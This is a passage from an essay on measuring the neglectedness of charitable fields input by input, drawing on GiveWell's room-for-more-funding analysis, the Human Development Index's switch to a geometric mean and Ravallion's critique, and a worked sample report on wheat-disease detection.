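Savoie broadly agreed that a limit is rarely absolute, but thought it was still a good predictor because, other things equal, an intervention is easier to run if nobody has to build a field of skilled people first. He accepted that the estimate could in principle include the cost of raising limits, but said nobody had done this. The closest example he knew of was GiveWell's ranking of funding gaps, which covers a single limit. He also warned against arguing from movements that had overcome their early shortages, since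 many others probably hadn't, and a movement's later success doesn't show that supporting it was a good decision at the time.

Abraham is right about what the estimate should contain, and Savoie is probably right that a rough ranking by limits is better than one by problem size. But Savoie's evidence has a similar selection problem. He says none of the charities his organisation examined, including ones that GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators recommend, had run short of people or animals to help. Evaluators choose charities partly for their ability to grow, so a charity that had nearly solved its problem would rarely be on their lists.

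Anyone who follows Abraham's proposal also has to avoid counting the same cost twice. As he noted later in the exchange, part of an ordinary donation already pays for fundraising and recruiting volunteers, so a charity's past cost per animal includes some of Z. The estimate should also allow for delay, as in the training example, because a surgeon who costs Z today may not operate for years.

### Whether money is what stops a charity from growing

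GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, asks what a charity would do with more money that it couldn't do otherwise, and calls this the charity's room for more funding. An excellent programme may have none if it lacks skilled labour, political support or suitable people to help. GiveWell argued, for example, that the surgery charity Smile Train was short of surgeons, not money.

In its first year, GiveWell asked grant applicants what a significant increase in funding would make possible, and later wrote that this approach was much harder than it sounds. Charities almost never say that they have enough money, so in late 2009 GiveWell began asking how a charity's activities would change at several levels of funding, and then checked what the charity did with the money it received. VillageReach, for example, at first showed room for several million dollars over six years. By early 2011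 it had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over the next several years.

GiveWell also advises against relying on earmarked gifts. If a group already planned to spend $200,000 on training and a donor gives it $100,000 to train supervisors, the group can move $100,000 of its own money elsewhere. The accounts will show that the gift paid for training, even though the group trains nobody extra. A donor who wants to relieve a particular shortage therefore has to know what the group would have done without the gift.

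In GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019), a funding gap is the total a charity believes it can use effectively minus what GiveWell expects its regular donors to give. A gap of this kind sounds like a container that is either full or not. Pablo, in *Room for more funding*, an EA Forum reference page, cites an argument by Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt that a curve of impact against funding is usually clearer and more accurate. The malaria field shows why. With 10 units of labour and σ at 0.5, the return to another unit of capital is

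50/(0.5 + 0.05K)²

where K is the capital the field already has. This falls smoothly as K grows. If a funder wants a return of at least 20, the field has room until it reaches about 22 units of capital. If the funder accepts 5, it has room until about 53. So a reported funding gap is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the standard behind it.

Room for more funding is a good measure for donors because it concerns the one input they supply, but it is less informative for anyone else. GiveWell concluded that the relief effort after Japan's 2011 earthquake had no room for more funding, because the government could afford the best response possible and was asking for only limited help. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, GiveWell found it unclear whether more money would help, since many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and it thought the large number of charities might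 be making things worse. A donor might reasonably have stayed away from both, but a logistics expert should have treated them differently, because Japan needed little outside help while Haiti was short of the expert's skills.

Animal Charity Evaluators used room for more funding as one of four criteria in 2022, mainly to check that a charity could use the donations a recommendation would bring. An evaluator could make the same check for hiring. A charity that could use five more managers but no more money would then be left off the list for donors but included on a list for job-seekers.

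### Scores that penalise imbalance

An assessor who must publish one number could choose one that falls when the inputs are out of balance. A well-known example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990 to compare countries' health, education and income. The index averages the three after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

Until 2010 the Human Development Index used the arithmetic mean of its health, education and income scores, so a country could make up for poor health with high income at a constant rate. It then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same arithmetic mean as three scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.36 instead of 0.5. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains that the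 three dimensions are intrinsically important and are at most imperfect substitutes.

UNDP describes both as members of a family of general means. With equal weights, this family has the same formula as CES, so choosing a mean also sets the value of σ.

UNDP combines the three dimensions of the Human Development Index (HDI) with a geometric mean, but uses an arithmetic mean within education. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which produce an HDI of 0.515. The education score is the average of 0.578 for the schooling children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling adults have had. UNDP accepts perfect substitution between these two because many countries with poorly educated adults are eager to enrol their children. An assessor could similarly add up inputs that replace one another easily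 and use a mean that penalises imbalance for the rest.

The two-field example shows how much the choice matters. A field with a lower score is worse equipped and so looks more neglected.

| Score | Malaria (100 capital, 10 labour) | Carbon (30 of each) | Looks more neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 30 | Carbon |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 | 30 | Carbon, barely |
| Minimum | 10 | 30 | Malaria |

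The worker should choose malaria and the donor should choose carbon, so none of these rankings can be right for both. Apart from the productivity term, the scores are the outputs calculated earlier for an infinite σ, a σ of 1 and a σ of 0. They measure how much a field produces rather than how much more it would produce with another worker. If the malaria field had 10 units of capital and 100 of labour, its three scores would not change, but it would need donors instead of workers.

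In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) criticised the new HDI for the trade-offs it implies. The index implicitly values a year of life expectancy at the increase in income that would keep a country's HDI unchanged if it lost that year. Ravallion put this value at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The value in the richest country was more than 17,000 times that in the poorest, while its average income was only 460 times as high.

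Zimbabwe's income was barely above the level that UNDP had set as zero, so its income score was tiny and a small rise in income multiplied it. Ravallion calculated in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that an income of $240 a head would be enough to catch up with the next country from the bottom, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Closing the gap through health alone would require a life expectancy of 154. In 2011, UNDP lowered the minimum income from $163 to $100 after realising that the geometric mean stops giving sensible results when a score is near zero.

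Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, replied that its trade-offs were irrelevant and that even calculating them was incorrect. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that Rodríguez had himself objected to the old index's trade-offs by rejecting it for allowing perfect substitution. Ravallion thought that an index by Satya Chakravarty could allow imperfect substitution with less objectionable results. But according to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible country rankings.

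Only part of this criticism applies to neglectedness. Valuing a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents is a moral judgment that most people would find shocking, but how much capital it takes to replace a worker is a question of fact, and the answer may well be extreme when a field has a hundred times as much of one input as of the other. The problem near zero does apply. If a field employs no lobbyists, a geometric mean that includes lobbyists is zero, however many researchers the field has and even if it doesn't need any lobbyists.

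Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, separates composites whose weights come from theory and practice, such as national income, from those whose designers can choose almost anything. A total in dollars is closer to the first kind, because market prices supply its weights, although those prices can be badly distorted. A geometric mean of researchers, compute and publicity would be the second kind. The weights in such composites can still affect where money goes. In one of Ravallion's examples, the World Bank divided its cheap loans among poor countries using an index with a weight of 0.68 on governance. He doubts that such composites add much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately. The case for a dashboard is even stronger for neglectedness, because different readers need different components.

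### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

Halstead would leave neglectedness out whenever an assessor can directly estimate what extra money would achieve. Donors ultimately want to know this, and the estimate doesn't depend on diminishing returns or the size of the whole problem. He cites Jason Matheny's calculation that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. An assessor can compare this with a health charity without knowing how much the world already spends on asteroids.

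A direct estimate doesn't remove bottlenecks, so someone still has to check that $20 billion would buy enough engineers and telescope time. The estimate also goes wrong if it uses a field's average results. With constant returns to scale, that average equals the figure implied by the resource total, so it misleads donors and workers by the same factors as the total does. *Room for more funding* similarly warns that the past average effectiveness of donations overstates their future effectiveness when returns diminish.

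A good direct estimate therefore states which input is growing and which stay fixed. Direct estimation is the best method for choosing between a few well-studied programmes, but it is much harder to use in a field without measured results. One reader told Halstead that it was hard to say what $1,000 would achieve in technical AI safety research, and easier to imagine the effect of doubling the field. Halstead accepts the usual framework for cases like this. An assessor can still ask about the effect of doubling, but for one input at a time instead of the whole field.

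### Whether more detail is worth the trouble

Another EA Forum commenter worried that a more precise framework would need more criteria and become too cumbersome. That is a serious drawback, because part of the framework's appeal is that people can read it quickly. Extra criteria also make double counting more likely. For example, a shortage of surgeons could lower a cause's rank three times if it is counted under tractability, as the limiting factor, and as a lack of room for funding.

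Separate scores avoid most of this, since they replace only one of the three factors with a short list. An assessor also needs the list only for fields that pass an initial screening based on the total. GiveWell similarly limited its funding analysis to charities it considered highly promising, because the work took so much of its own time and the charities' time.

| Method | What the assessor needs | Whom it suits | Main weakness |
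|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each input | Amounts, costs and output elasticities | Donors and workers comparing fields | Elasticities are hard to estimate |
| First limit | Obtainable inputs, and the amount needed per person helped | Founders of charities | Ranks a field low for people with the scarce skill |
| Room for more funding | Plans at several levels of funding | Donors | Leaves out inputs other than money |
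| Geometric mean or minimum | Amounts, units and a choice of σ | People monitoring overall balance | Doesn't identify the missing input |
| Direct cost-effectiveness | Measured effects of adding one input | People choosing between known programmes | Often impossible in new fields |

### A sample report

Suppose a field that works on early detection of wheat disease spends $50 million a year, which gives it a neglectedness score of 6.6 on the 80,000 Hours scale. The table shows what an assessor could publish beside that score. The return column divides the return on an extra dollar's worth of each input by the return that the total implies, so 1 means the total gives the right return for that input. The main value assumes a σ of 1, and the brackets show the range for σ between 2 and 0.5.

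| Input | Amount | Yearly trend | Return per dollar | Time to turn money into more | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff who can supervise | 20 people, $4 million | +2% | 3.4 (3.0–4.3) | 4 years | Medium: most managers agree |
| Junior researchers | 120 people, $12 million | +30% | 0.7 (0.6–1.0) | 1 year | Medium: many good applicants |
| Laboratory time and computing | $14 million | +10% | 0.9 (0.8–1.1) | 6 months | High: prices and waiting times are known |
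| Other purchases | $20 million | +25% | 0.5 (0.4–0.7) | Immediate | Medium: some grants are unspent |
| Farms that allow trials | 30 farms | No change | No price; one more farm adds 0.3% to output | 1 to 2 years, and money helps little | Low: only two groups answered |

The returns come from asking managers how much output would rise if one input doubled. Their answers, in the order of the table, were 21%, 13%, 19%, 15% and 7%. Asking about every input provides a check on σ, because with constant returns to scale the elasticities should add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.29 if σ is 0.5, 1.00 if it is 1 and 0.87 if it is 2. A σ near 1 fits best, although the answers are too rough to rule out 0.5 or 2.

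On the 80,000 Hours scale, the field scores 7.7 for senior staff and 6.0 for other purchases. One more supervisor would raise output by 1.4%, about nine times as much as one more junior researcher would. If the managers' estimate of the gain from doubling supervisors were twice the true gain, the return to supervisors would fall from 3.4 to about 1.8, still the highest in the table.

A donor's choice depends on the deadline. Suppose a newly trained supervisor costs twice as much as one already in the field. Over ten years, money for training has an average return of 3.4/2 × 6/10, or about 1.0, compared with 0.85 for laboratory time, allowing for its six-month delay. With a five-year deadline, the return on training falls to 0.3 and the return on laboratory time to 0.8, so the donor should pay for laboratory time.

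The assessor should also date the table, because the balance between inputs can change quickly. If junior researchers keep increasing by 30% a year, there will be 69% more of them in two years but only 4% more people to supervise them.
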